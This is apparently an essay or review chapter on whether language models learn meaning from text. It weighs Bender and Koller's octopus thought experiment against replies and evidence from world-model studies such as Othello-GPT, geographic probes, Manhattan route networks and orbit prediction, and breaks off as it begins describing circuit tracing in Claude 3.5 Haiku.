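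The arithmetic prediction failed almost at once. The blogger Gwern Branwen gave Bender and Koller's prompts to GPT-3, which was also a pure next-token predictor, and it got the sums right, as Julian Michael recounts in *To Dissect an Octopus* (July 2020). Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, explains that they overlooked how a learner that prefers simple explanations can find the rule behind its data, much as astronomers worked out the motions of the planets by watching lights in the sky. A network that sees enough sums may learn to add, because adding is simpler than storing every answer.

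Branwen also got reasonable-sounding advice about the bear, but only after carefully adjusting the prompt. Michael was unimpressed, because GPT-3 had probably seen something like the National Park Service's advice on bears, and the example was supposed to show how B copes with something new. Current chatbots don't need a carefully adjusted prompt. Anyone who types in A's plea is likely to be told not to run, to back away slowly and to keep the sticks for a last resort, and can then add details that no park leaflet covers. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, note that language models now reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typing to both. The octopus's task was easier than passing such a test, because A had no reason to be suspicious.

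These answers count against the behavioural prediction. Bender and Koller said that the bear problem requires a mapping from words to real-world things. If a system answers many variations of it well, either the system has such a mapping or the problem doesn't require one. They could object that current chatbots have learned from more than form because they have had post-training. But the people who rate a chatbot's answers don't show it any bears or sticks, so if their ratings made the difference, the chatbot had already learned most of what it needed from text.

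Their general prediction is harder to test. Michael points out that they predict only that *some* test will expose the system, so passing any given test can't refute the prediction. He also thinks GPT-2's bad answers were weaker evidence than they seemed, because GPT-2 learned to continue web text, which includes many stories in which a survivalist talks nonsense.

No answer from O, however good, can refute Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. They can say again that advice about the bear is just another string of words, and that A is the one who makes sense of it. But in the original story, the bear eats A because O lacks understanding. If O's advice saves A's life, then understanding in their sense was not needed for the task they chose to show its importance.

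By 2020 researchers had begun training translation systems on separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller conceded that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion that meaning cannot be learned from text alone. To keep that conclusion, they would have to say that accurate translation does not require understanding. Bender's 2026 example of choosing the right French word for "they" assumes that translating accurately does require understanding.

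### Meaning inside the network of words

Some critics reject the premise that meaning requires a connection to something outside language. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts. On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role semantics, knowing what "justice" means is largely knowing how it relates to concepts such as fairness, punishment and desert. Both "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" have meaning, although justice is not an object and a perpetual motion machine cannot exist. Text is full of evidence about how concepts relate, so a language model could learn these relations.

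The theory that a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts works better for "justice" than for "coconut". Millière and Buckner also describe problems with it that are older than language models. If a concept's meaning depends on its whole network of relations, changing one belief could change the meaning of every concept. The philosopher Ned Block, who developed the theory, also counted links to the senses and to action as part of a concept's role, and a text-only model doesn't have these in any straightforward way. It is also unclear whether a model that has learned which sentences tend to come after others has learned which conclusions can be inferred from which premises.

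The Stanford computer scientist Christopher Manning holds a related view and became Bender's main opponent on this question. In *You Are Not a Parrot* (Weil, 2023), he calls treating meaning purely as a mapping to the world "a narrow position". His best-known example is the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has held one has some idea of what the word means, but so does someone who has only heard that it is like a traditional Indian oboe. Manning concludes that meaning comes in degrees and that language models have some of it.

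Durt replies in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* that the description of a shehnai helps only because the listener already knows what an oboe is. He distinguishes a word's "co-text", the words around it, from its context, which also includes the situation in which people use it. Language models have only the co-text, and someone who knew "shehnai" only by its relations to other unknown words would not understand any of them. Harnad's dictionary argument makes the same point, and I think Durt is right that the shehnai does not refute it. Everyone in the dispute agrees that some words can be learned from others, but they disagree about whether this is possible when the learner knows none of the words to start with.

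### Words that already refer

Another reply is that meaning does depend on a connection to things outside language, but each speaker doesn't have to make that connection personally. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a name refers to someone through a chain of use that goes back to an initial naming. Someone who knows only that Feynman was "a physicist or something" still refers to Feynman, because they picked up the name from others who were talking about him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this to language models. Models are trained on words that people used to refer to things, so if a model counts as a member of the language community, its words refer to the same things.

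Kripke thought that to refer to something by name, a speaker must *intend* to use the name as the people they learned it from did, and it's unclear whether a model can intend anything. Millière and Buckner survey several ways around this. One is that the model's design can replace the intention, because developers built the model to continue existing patterns of use. Another is that reference needs no intention, since a name can pass from one speaker to another by mechanical repetition. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare models to other technologies for handling text, whose output gets its meaning from what people wrote. They also found a difficulty for this comparison, because a model can draw a picture out of typed characters and invent names for its parts that nobody in the training data used for those things.

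If a model's words inherit their reference from human use, the claim that its output is meaningless until somebody reads it is false. This is a much weaker objection to Bender and Koller, who were asking what the model learns. The names in a printed encyclopedia refer to real people through the same chains of use, but the encyclopedia understands nothing. A model's word "coconut" could likewise refer to coconuts even if the model were no better than O at picking one out from a pile of fruit.

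### How much of the relation text can reveal

Bender and Koller argue at most length for the premise that expressions alone carry too little information. They rely partly on research on children, who learn words by attending to the same thing as a caregiver and don't pick up a language from television. Dutch children who choose to watch German programmes, for example, do not learn German from them. But this evidence is a poor guide to machines, because those children didn't learn German grammar either, while language models learn grammar very well from text alone, as Bender and Koller partly acknowledge.

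Michael's main objection is that statistical methods routinely learn things that aren't in the data. A program can infer hidden states from the observations they produce, though not which state is which. He imagines an octopus that has worked out from text where every colour word lies on three scales, light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out, without knowing what any of these words mean. It comes ashore and asks A to demonstrate the ends of each scale. It can then use "lavender" correctly, though nobody has shown it anything lavender. Michael concludes that the octopus learned the word partly underwater and partly on land.

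One of the two parts can be much smaller than the other. Suppose the octopus's map of colour words has the same layout as a three-dimensional map of actual colours, except that it is turned, shifted and stretched. Twelve numbers describe such a change, and each colour that A shows the octopus fixes three of them. Four well-chosen colours are therefore enough to match the maps, whether the octopus knows fifty colour words or five thousand. With no examples, it may be unable to tell which end of a scale is light.

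Bender accepted part of this point in the conference's online chat, which Michael quotes. She wrote that with a "toe hold" in the world, a learner could in principle use the structure of language to get a long way. The premise then becomes a claim about how big a toehold the learner needs, and a small one may be enough. Bender and Koller mention that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, short checks in which programmers state what a function should return, but they say a learner could use these only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. Michael answers that predicting the next token is enough, because a good way to predict the expected result in a test is to work out what the function returns.

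In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) examined mathematically how much a learner can work out from such clues, which they call assertions. In a simplified version of their setting, the learner can ask whether any two expressions have equal values in a given context. It must assign each expression a representation so that two expressions share one if and only if they mean the same thing, but it does not have to find out what the values are.

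If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in plain arithmetic, the learner can succeed. Given "2 + 2", it goes through all expressions in a fixed order and stops at the first one equal to "2 + 2", perhaps "4". It does the same for "3 + 1" and also gets "4", so the two share a representation. The search always ends because every expression equals itself.

A learner can fail when the value of an expression depends on context. Suppose a language contains the expression "*n* < *M*", where *n* varies with context and *M* is a fixed limit that the learner can't see. If there is no limit, the expression is true in every context and means the same as "true". If the limit is a million, the two expressions agree until *n* reaches a million and then differ. A learner that has checked every *n* up to 1,000 can't tell these languages apart, and however many cases it checks, some higher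 limit would fit them all. If it stops checking and gives the two expressions the same representation, it is wrong in the language with a limit. If it never stops, it never produces a representation. So no program can assign representations that correctly reflect sameness of meaning in all such languages.

This is a real limit, but it isn't specific to text. A learner that could run "*n* < *M*" on any input would also see only finitely many results, so it would face the same limit. The theorem also requires exact success in every possible language, which nobody expects of a child. Merrill and colleagues discuss how their formal model differs from natural language and conclude that ungrounded models appear fundamentally limited. Their proof supports the weaker conclusion that assertions don't *guarantee* full recovery of meaning. In a section of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation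 Models* (2021), Christopher Potts and colleagues judged that nobody had a definitive reason to think such models could never understand language, and Merrill's proof doesn't provide one.

### Comparing text with perception

If text reveals the structure of the world, then what a network learns from text should resemble what people see or cameras record. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) explains why this resemblance matters for the octopus thought experiment. The thought experiment is most persuasive to readers who assume that a representation can be about coconuts only if it has a causal link to them. Some philosophers think a match in structure could be enough instead, and researchers can measure such a match.

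In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the distances between representations of colour words in models trained only on text with distances in a standard colour space, which reflects how different two colours look to people. The distances corresponded significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. Part of the variation in the match was related to how people use the words, such as which other words each one usually goes with.

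In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested something close to Michael's octopus. They drew a small grid in text characters, showed a model what "left" meant in it and tested the model on "right". They ran similar tests with colours. Smaller models did poorly, but the largest version of GPT-3 learned the concepts it was shown and generalised to several others. The experiment's weakness is that the grid was also text, so the model never had to connect a word to anything but other symbols.

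Jack Merullo, Pavlick and their colleagues used real images later that year. They connected a vision network to a text-only language model by training a linear map between them, leaving both networks unchanged. A linear map can rotate and stretch the vision network's output but cannot compute anything complicated. With this map, the language model could describe pictures and answer questions about them roughly as well as some systems whose developers had also trained the larger networks. One of the vision networks they tested had never learned from labels or captions. It conveyed visual properties, such as whether an animal was large, as well as the others did, but it was worse at conveying which animal it was. This suggests that some of the fine divisions between categories come from language.

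In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a general explanation, the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that pictures and sentences both reflect the same reality, so networks that model either kind of data well should come to represent that reality in similar ways. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), they tested this by checking whether different models place the same items close together. In a common version of the test, researchers take 1,024 captioned images. For each image, they find the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten captions most similar to its own according to a language model, then count how many of the ten match. Two unrelated models would average about 0.1 matches by chance. Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models agreed more closely with vision models.

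Some of that agreement could come from the method. Researchers usually report the score for the best-matching pair of layers. A language model with 32 layers and a vision model with 24 give 768 pairs, so the best score will be high partly by chance. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) corrects for this by shuffling which caption goes with which image 500 times and comparing the real score with the shuffled ones. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) objects that most of the evidence is coarse, because it averages over a whole collection and can miss failures where small differences in meaning matter.

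The trend has held up fairly well. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that the agreement between vision and language models reflects subtle distinctions that people also make. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that more capable language models still align better with vision models, even among newer models, if the captions are clean and informative. But a text model and a vision model still agree far less than two models of the same kind do, so their representations are similar but not the same.

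*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) offers a reason for the gap. It proves that separately trained networks learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if their data depict the same world and their training matches different views of the same situation. Next-token prediction doesn't do this matching, and it is an inefficient way to reach agreement with vision. A text network with 109 million parameters, trained by matching, aligned with vision better than language models 660 times its size. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) also finds that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation.

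If only a rotation separates the two, connecting them takes relatively few matched examples. Fixing a rotation in a space of 1,000 dimensions takes about 1,000, whereas a model reads trillions of tokens. The real match is looser, so more examples would be necessary. These studies are still strong evidence that text carries information about what things are like. They are weaker evidence against the claim that text alone can't connect a word to its object, because in each study people supplied the connection by choosing the colours, drawing the grid or pairing the images with captions.

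### Training on more than text

The premise that training data contain only expressions was true of the models Bender and Koller discussed. They defined a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and said their argument does not apply to models with further training on tasks that specify how pieces of text relate in meaning. They also accepted that a system could conceivably learn meaning from text combined with other data, to the extent that the other data represent what speakers intend. Developers have since added several kinds of data to training.

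| Addition to training | What the model receives | What it supplies from Bender and Koller's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | People's judgements of its answers | A sign of whether a reply did what A wanted |
| Running code | The real output of programs | The inputs and outputs missing from the Java example |
| Captioned images | Pictures that people have described | The link missing between the English text and the photographs |
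| Audio | Speech and other sounds | For recorded speech, mostly another kind of form; for the sound of a shehnai, a link to the thing itself |

The argument therefore doesn't cover today's chatbots, although people often cite it against them. The chatbots may still understand nothing, since a model can have the right data and fail to learn from it.

Durt argues that the additions make no difference because a model has direct access only to written text, even when that text represents a picture or a recording. This misdescribes many current models, which turn patches of an image into lists of numbers without writing any words. Durt could reply that numbers are only more symbols, as Searle did in 1980 when critics suggested connecting the Chinese room to a camera. But people also depend on signals, in the optic nerve, to see a coconut. If a signal caused by a coconut can't help to connect a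 word to coconuts, it is hard to see how people make that connection.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière give a more precise account of what would be enough. They ask how a network's lists of numbers could be about anything, and call this the vector grounding problem, after Harnad's symbol grounding problem. Their answer draws on a theory that philosophers developed for animals. On that theory, a state in a frog's brain represents flies if flies reliably cause it and evolution kept it because it helped frogs catch them. If a passing bee sets it off, the frog has made a mistake, because the state is for catching flies. A network's states could pass the same test if they carry information about the world and training kept them because they carry it.

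Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that post-training with human ratings may meet this condition. If raters prefer true answers about bears, training strengthens whatever internal states track the facts about bears, and those states acquire the function of tracking them. They think that pretraining alone might achieve this in limited domains. On their view, a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding, because grounding depends on why training kept a state, not on which sense supplied the information. But raters can reward an answer for sounding true. A state that training kept for that reason would have the function of tracking what raters believe about bears, which is usually close to the facts but can differ from them.

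## Whether models build internal models of the world

Researchers can test whether a network keeps track of the things its text describes without first agreeing on what its words mean. In 2021 Bender, Gebru and their co-authors denied that a language model's text is grounded in any "model of the world", but they didn't define the term. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to psychology. In 1943 Kenneth Craik proposed that animals carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads and use it to try out actions before taking them. In 1948 Edward Tolman showed that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked, which they could not have done if they had only memorised a list of turns.

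Saying that a rat has a model of a maze could mean three things. The weakest is that its brain activity contains *decodable information*, so someone recording the activity could work out where the rat is. A stronger claim is that the rat has a *used representation*, so altering the activity would make the rat turn as if it were somewhere else. The strongest is that the rat has a *coherent model*, a single consistent map that it can also use for routes it has never taken. People make the same three claims about networks, and each needs different evidence.

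| Claim about a network | Evidence for it | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable information | A probe reads the fact correctly in new cases, and does much worse on an untrained network | The network may never use the information |
| Used representation | Changing the representation changes the output in the way the altered situation requires | The representation may work only in familiar situations, or may be one of several routes to the output |
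| Coherent model | The network copes with changed situations and new tasks that depend on the same facts | A failure may come from the format of the data, and a success from practice on similar cases |

### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked for a world model in a network trained only on records of Othello games. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, they flip the trapped discs to their own colour. For example, if black holds C4 and white holds D4, black can play E4 and turn the disc on D4 black. The record lists this move only as "E4", so the colour of D4 has to be worked out from the whole sequence of moves.

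The researchers trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in Othello using only records of games. Each game was like a sentence in a language of 60 words, one for each square that players can fill. The network started with random parameters and was given no information about the rules, which squares were neighbours or even that the words stood for squares. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Another version was trained on only about 140,000 championship games, and its top prediction was illegal 5% of the time.

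Memorised games can't explain these results. Li and colleagues trained another version without games that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's internal activity. A linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activity by a fixed weight and adds up the results, got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than the 27% on a network with random parameters. A nonlinear probe, which is itself a small neural network, got only 1.7% wrong. The same kind of probe got about 25% wrong on the random network, so its accuracy on Othello-GPT must have come mostly from what Othello-GPT had learned, rather than from the probe working out the board by itself.

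To find out whether the network used this information, the researchers altered its activity partway through the calculation until the probe's reading for one square changed. A different board position has different legal moves, so a network that relies on the board should predict the legal moves of the edited position. Measured against those moves, its predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. For positions that no sequence of legal moves can produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. None of those positions had appeared in its training data, so the network must have been deriving legal moves from the board it represented.

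*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explained why the linear probe had failed. The rules are the same for both players, so the network only needs to track which discs belong to the player about to move. If its activity encodes "mine" and "yours", a black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's, so a linear probe's fixed weights can't identify black discs on both players' turns. A linear probe trained to tell mine, yours and empty apart classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. Nanda and colleagues could also turn a disc over by adding one list of numbers to the activity at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is missing, because the researchers may have chosen the wrong labels.

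The network also has ways to predict moves without its internal board. In the second half of a game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Few squares are empty at that stage of the game, so simpler rules may be enough. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions in these positions, which suggests that the network combines several methods.

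*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report by researchers in a training programme under Nanda, examined how the network works out the state of the board. It describes many rules that each cover a small part of the board. For example, if a player has filled A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This rule goes wrong when B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers correct the mistake. The researchers also found single neurons that respond to particular lines of discs. Othello has 1,036 such lines that make a move legal, and neurons in three of the eight layers matched about three-quarters of them almost perfectly. The researchers' best guess was that the network uses many independent rules, though they couldn't rule out that it also has one compact method.

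People who commented on the report gave two reasons to doubt that a bag of rules is the opposite of a world model. One pointed out that even a tidy program for checking moves runs on a processor as a long series of local checks. Another noted that the obvious method, updating the board after every move, can take 60 steps in sequence, while the network has only eight layers. Both points seem right. For the network to have a representation of the board that it uses, its rules must together produce the correct board, and they nearly always do.

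The rules matter more for whether the model is coherent, because rules that fit common positions may fail in rare ones. The experiment with impossible positions doesn't settle this, because the researchers put those boards in by hand and so skipped the step where the network works out the board from the moves.

Later studies extended the finding to other models. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that a linear probe can recover the board state even from a single-layer version of Othello-GPT, so information can be decodable after very little processing. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. Without labelled examples, they matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, and the features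 were very similar across models.

Othello-GPT refutes the claim that a network trained only on sequences of symbols cannot have a world model. But Othello is an unusually favourable case, because a list of moves determines the board exactly and every move in it is legal, whereas ordinary text leaves out most of the world and describes some of it wrongly. The experiment therefore does not establish how often models trained on ordinary text learn representations of the world that they use to make predictions.

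### Program states, places and dates

Computer programs are a step closer to ordinary text. Bender and Koller had argued that code alone contains no information about how to execute it. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023), Jin and Rinard trained a language model on simple programs they had generated, then used probes to look for representations of a program's state after each command. They concluded that the model had learned to represent what the programs do. Their training data paired each program with a few examples of its input and output, so the experiment was closer to Bender and Koller's variant with unit tests than to their case of code alone.

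Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, studied models trained on ordinary text, mainly Meta's Llama 2 family. They ran nearly 40,000 names of places around the world through each model and recorded its internal activity at the last token of each name. They trained a linear probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude from that activity. For the largest model, the probe explained 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places left out of its training. Similar probes on that model explained 84% of the variation in the death dates of historical figures, but only 36% for locations within New York City. Larger models generally gave better results.

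Gurnee and Tegmark recognised that such a probe could succeed without any map in the model. If the model only represents which country a place is in, the probe can learn where each country lies during its own training and put every town at the country's centre. They therefore trained probes without any places from a given country, then tested them on that country. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was, which is 0.5 for random guessing. For the largest model, leaving out the country raised this error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model itself represents location.

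The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Muddles about models* (2023), accepted the measurements but rejected the conclusion. He argued that correlations in text already contain geographic information, because people mention Dallas and Austin in sentences about Texas, and Chicago and Milwaukee in sentences about the Great Lakes. Researchers had recovered rough maps from text with much simpler methods as early as 2009. In Gurnee and Tegmark's plot, dozens of cities lay in the Atlantic Ocean. Marcus's co-author Ernest Davis suggested asking the model for the distance between one of these misplaced cities and a correctly placed one. He bet that the answer would not depend on the positions the probe had found, and thought this would show that the model doesn't use them.

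The argument about correlations is weaker than it looks, because it explains how geography got into the model and so supports the view that text carries information about the world. Gurnee and Tegmark also note that the earlier studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. Davis's argument is stronger, because the evidence for the map comes only from probes. Gurnee and Tegmark partly agree, since they call the representations "basic ingredients" of a world model and say they only conjecture the rest.

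They did offer some evidence that a model uses the dates it represents. In a smaller Llama 2 model, they found a neuron whose activity tracks when a work came out. They gave the model prompts stating that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19", and fixed the neuron at a range of values. In each case, this could change the decade the model predicted. This shows a model using such a representation only on a very small scale, and it doesn't answer Davis's question about distances. But if decodable information counts as a model of the world, the claim that language models have none was already wrong for models available in 2023.

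### Directions through Manhattan

Researchers had often judged whether a network understands a game by checking whether its moves are legal. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that this test can reveal little. They imagined a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 squares high, until the grid is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, because every column has room until near the end.

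Their stricter tests compare longer continuations. Two sequences should permit exactly the same continuations if they lead to the same situation, and different ones if they don't. For example, two drivers with the same destination who reach the same corner should have the same streets open to them, whichever routes they took to get there.

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to networks that learned to give directions in Manhattan. They generated routes, written as lists of compass directions, from the start and end points of real taxi rides and a map with 4,580 intersections. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly altered the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks through the city.

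They also added detours. At each step, with a set probability, they replaced the network's turn with a random legal one that left the destination reachable.

| Measure | Shortest routes | Routes varied for traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal (rounded) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe reads the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Same continuations for the same situation | 10% | 5% | 50% |
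| Finds the continuations that separate two situations | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Valid routes with no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, detours at 1% of steps | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, detours at 10% of steps | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, detours at 75% of steps | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The network trained on shortest routes shows that a model can meet a weak definition of "world model" without meeting a stronger one. Its location could be decoded and its directions were nearly perfect, but a few forced turns ruined most of its routes. It had learned to follow efficient routes between places but much less about how the streets connect.

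The random-walk network is a harder case. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map that its directions implied, giving it the benefit of the doubt wherever they could. The map included streets labelled "north-west" that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. To test whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, and the map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one. Yet the network still gave valid routes 97% of the time when detours interrupted half of its steps. An incoherent map can evidently be good enough for a demanding task, so coherence comes in degrees.

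Whether a model builds a world model also seems to depend on how varied its training data is. Vafa and colleagues tested the two main versions of Othello-GPT. The one trained on championship games did poorly on both measures and failed as soon as they forced it to make unexpected moves. The one trained on random games did well on both measures and played almost perfectly even when forced to make such moves. People who see only expert play get few chances to learn what happens after a bad move, and the same seems to be true of networks. This matters for language models because their training text is a mixture of the two kinds of data. Much of it follows familiar patterns, but there is so much text that it also covers many unusual situations.

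Vafa and colleagues also tested eight general-purpose language models on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two incomplete sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible. It scored 21% on this measure, and the best model, a version of Qwen 1.5, scored 53%. A system that kept a list of the remaining arrangements would score 100%. All eight models predate the reasoning models, which can write such a list before answering, so the scores are evidence about an earlier generation.

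### Planetary orbits

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and could predict them very accurately without knowing what caused them. Isaac Newton later derived the same orbits from a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the law behind them.

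Researchers trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems explained over 99.99% of the variation in position. The researchers reasoned that how a learner generalises from a few examples shows what it has understood, so they trained the network further on a new task, predicting the gravitational force on each planet in our solar system. They gave it the true forces at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

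Next they trained it on force strengths from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. According to Newton, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include the distance. As a control, the researchers gave a simpler learner the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

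Vafa and colleagues ran a related test on Othello. They assigned each board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network on 100 examples and checked whether it gave the same label to different sequences of moves that lead to the same position. On this test, a network that had already learned to predict Othello moves did about 70% as well as a perfect system, and no better than a network that had never seen the game. It was also worse than that second network at telling different positions apart.

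The reason may be that it grouped together positions with the same legal moves. When the researchers trained networks of another design to output the whole board, the networks often got squares wrong but produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. They had kept the information needed to predict the next move and lost some of the rest. This doesn't contradict the earlier Othello results, because a network can contain an accurate representation of the board and use it to predict moves, but still fail to use it when learning something else from a few examples.

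Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the design of the orbit experiment caused much of the failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. An untrained network has no information about which bins are close together, so it has to learn this during training. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned it only roughly. A circular orbit came out as four blurry clouds, and a network that represents distance this poorly could hardly find a law that depends on it.

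They therefore trained networks on plain numbers instead of tokens and added small random errors to the positions during training, so that the networks learned to recover from their own mistakes. They also varied how many past positions a network could use and probed each network for two sets of quantities. The figures are the share of the variation that a linear probe explained.

| Positions the network could use | Shape of the ellipse (Kepler) | Gravitational force (Newton) |
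|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.8% | about 90% |
| 2 | about 90% | 99.9% |

A network given a hundred past positions in an orbit can fit an ellipse to them and continue it. Two positions don't show the shape of the orbit, but they are exactly what Newton's law requires, because over a short interval the last two positions and the force determine the next one. The networks given more positions predicted orbits better, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to errors. Training for accurate prediction therefore did not push them toward Newton's law.

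This reply changes what the orbit study shows, because a network can fail to find Newton's law and still have a model of the solar system, as Kepler did. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can test only for a world model that the researchers specify in advance. But Liu and colleagues don't fully answer them. Their evidence comes from probes, which show that information about the force can be decoded from the networks, not that the networks could use it in a new task. They also had to know the answer before they could choose a window of two positions. Liu and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction is necessary for a world model but not sufficient, and they expect a curve-fitter to fail on orbits unlike any it has seen.

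Neither study involved text. Unlike a network trained only on coordinates, a chatbot can state Newton's law, because physicists have written it down many times. The orbit results therefore bear less on whether chatbots know physics than on whether accurate prediction is enough to show that a system has found the underlying cause.

### Larger language models since 2025

Later studies have looked for representations that general-purpose language models use. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies a part of the models' activity that encodes the positions of objects. Changing this activity shifted the positions the models represented, and the experiments gave evidence that the models use these positions to make predictions. The map of cities found in 2023 lacked this kind of evidence, though it concerned places on Earth rather than objects in a scene.

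A model may also represent something without always using it. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tests whether a model can infer a layout from its prompt and then perform a different task on it. This is harder than following an instruction such as "move two steps to the right", because rotating or reflecting the layout changes the meaning of "right". As the title states, a few worked examples in the prompt lead the model to use the representation. If so, a model that fails such a task may still have the relevant information, and an intervention that has no effect with one prompt may have an effect with another.

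Evidence for coherence is more mixed. *LLM world models are mental* (2025) tested language models on the mechanics of pulley systems. Their answers were partly consistent with reasoning over an internal representation of the pulleys. But the answers were inconsistent between mirrored versions of the same problem, even though mirroring a pulley system doesn't change how it works. The study looked only at the models' output, so it can't show whether the representation was faulty or the models failed to apply it.

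Some researchers think this unreliability is unavoidable. In 2022 the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that models that generate text one token at a time lack world models in principle, and he proposed a different design. He uses "world model" to mean something that predicts the results of actions and so allows planning, which is close to a coherent model. *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the question as contested in October 2026. The random-walk network counts against the claim that such models must lack world models, since it generated directions one token at a time and they still worked after repeated detours.

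The 2021 claim that language models have no model of the world is therefore wrong if "model of the world" means decodable information. It is also wrong as a general claim about representations that models actually use, since researchers have found these in both small networks and large language models. It is still defensible to say that a model's representations may be patchy, and good output in familiar situations is poor evidence that they fit together. But even this narrower claim describes particular systems, not a limit on what prediction can produce, because the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games passed a coherence test that the version trained on championship games failed. The clearest negative results also come from small networks trained on a single task and from language models released by 2024, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

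## What has been found inside large models as they answer

A probe can only find what researchers decide to look for, such as the state of an Othello board. In March 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published a method for tracing a model's answer back through the internal computation that produced it. The trace should lead straight from the question to the answer if the model is recalling a familiar string of words, and should show intermediate steps if the model works the answer out.

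### How researchers trace an answer

Most large language models alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token to another, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each token. An MLP layer consists of neurons, simple units that add up their inputs and respond more or less strongly depending on the total. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to understand a model by studying each neuron separately. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts.

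In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues got around this by training a second network to reproduce what the MLP layers do. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, the largest version had 30 million units, called features. Training penalised the use of many features at once, so only about 235 were active at a typical token. Researchers can often label a feature, for example as "Texas", by reading the passages that activate it. A circuit is a group of features that interact to produce some behaviour.

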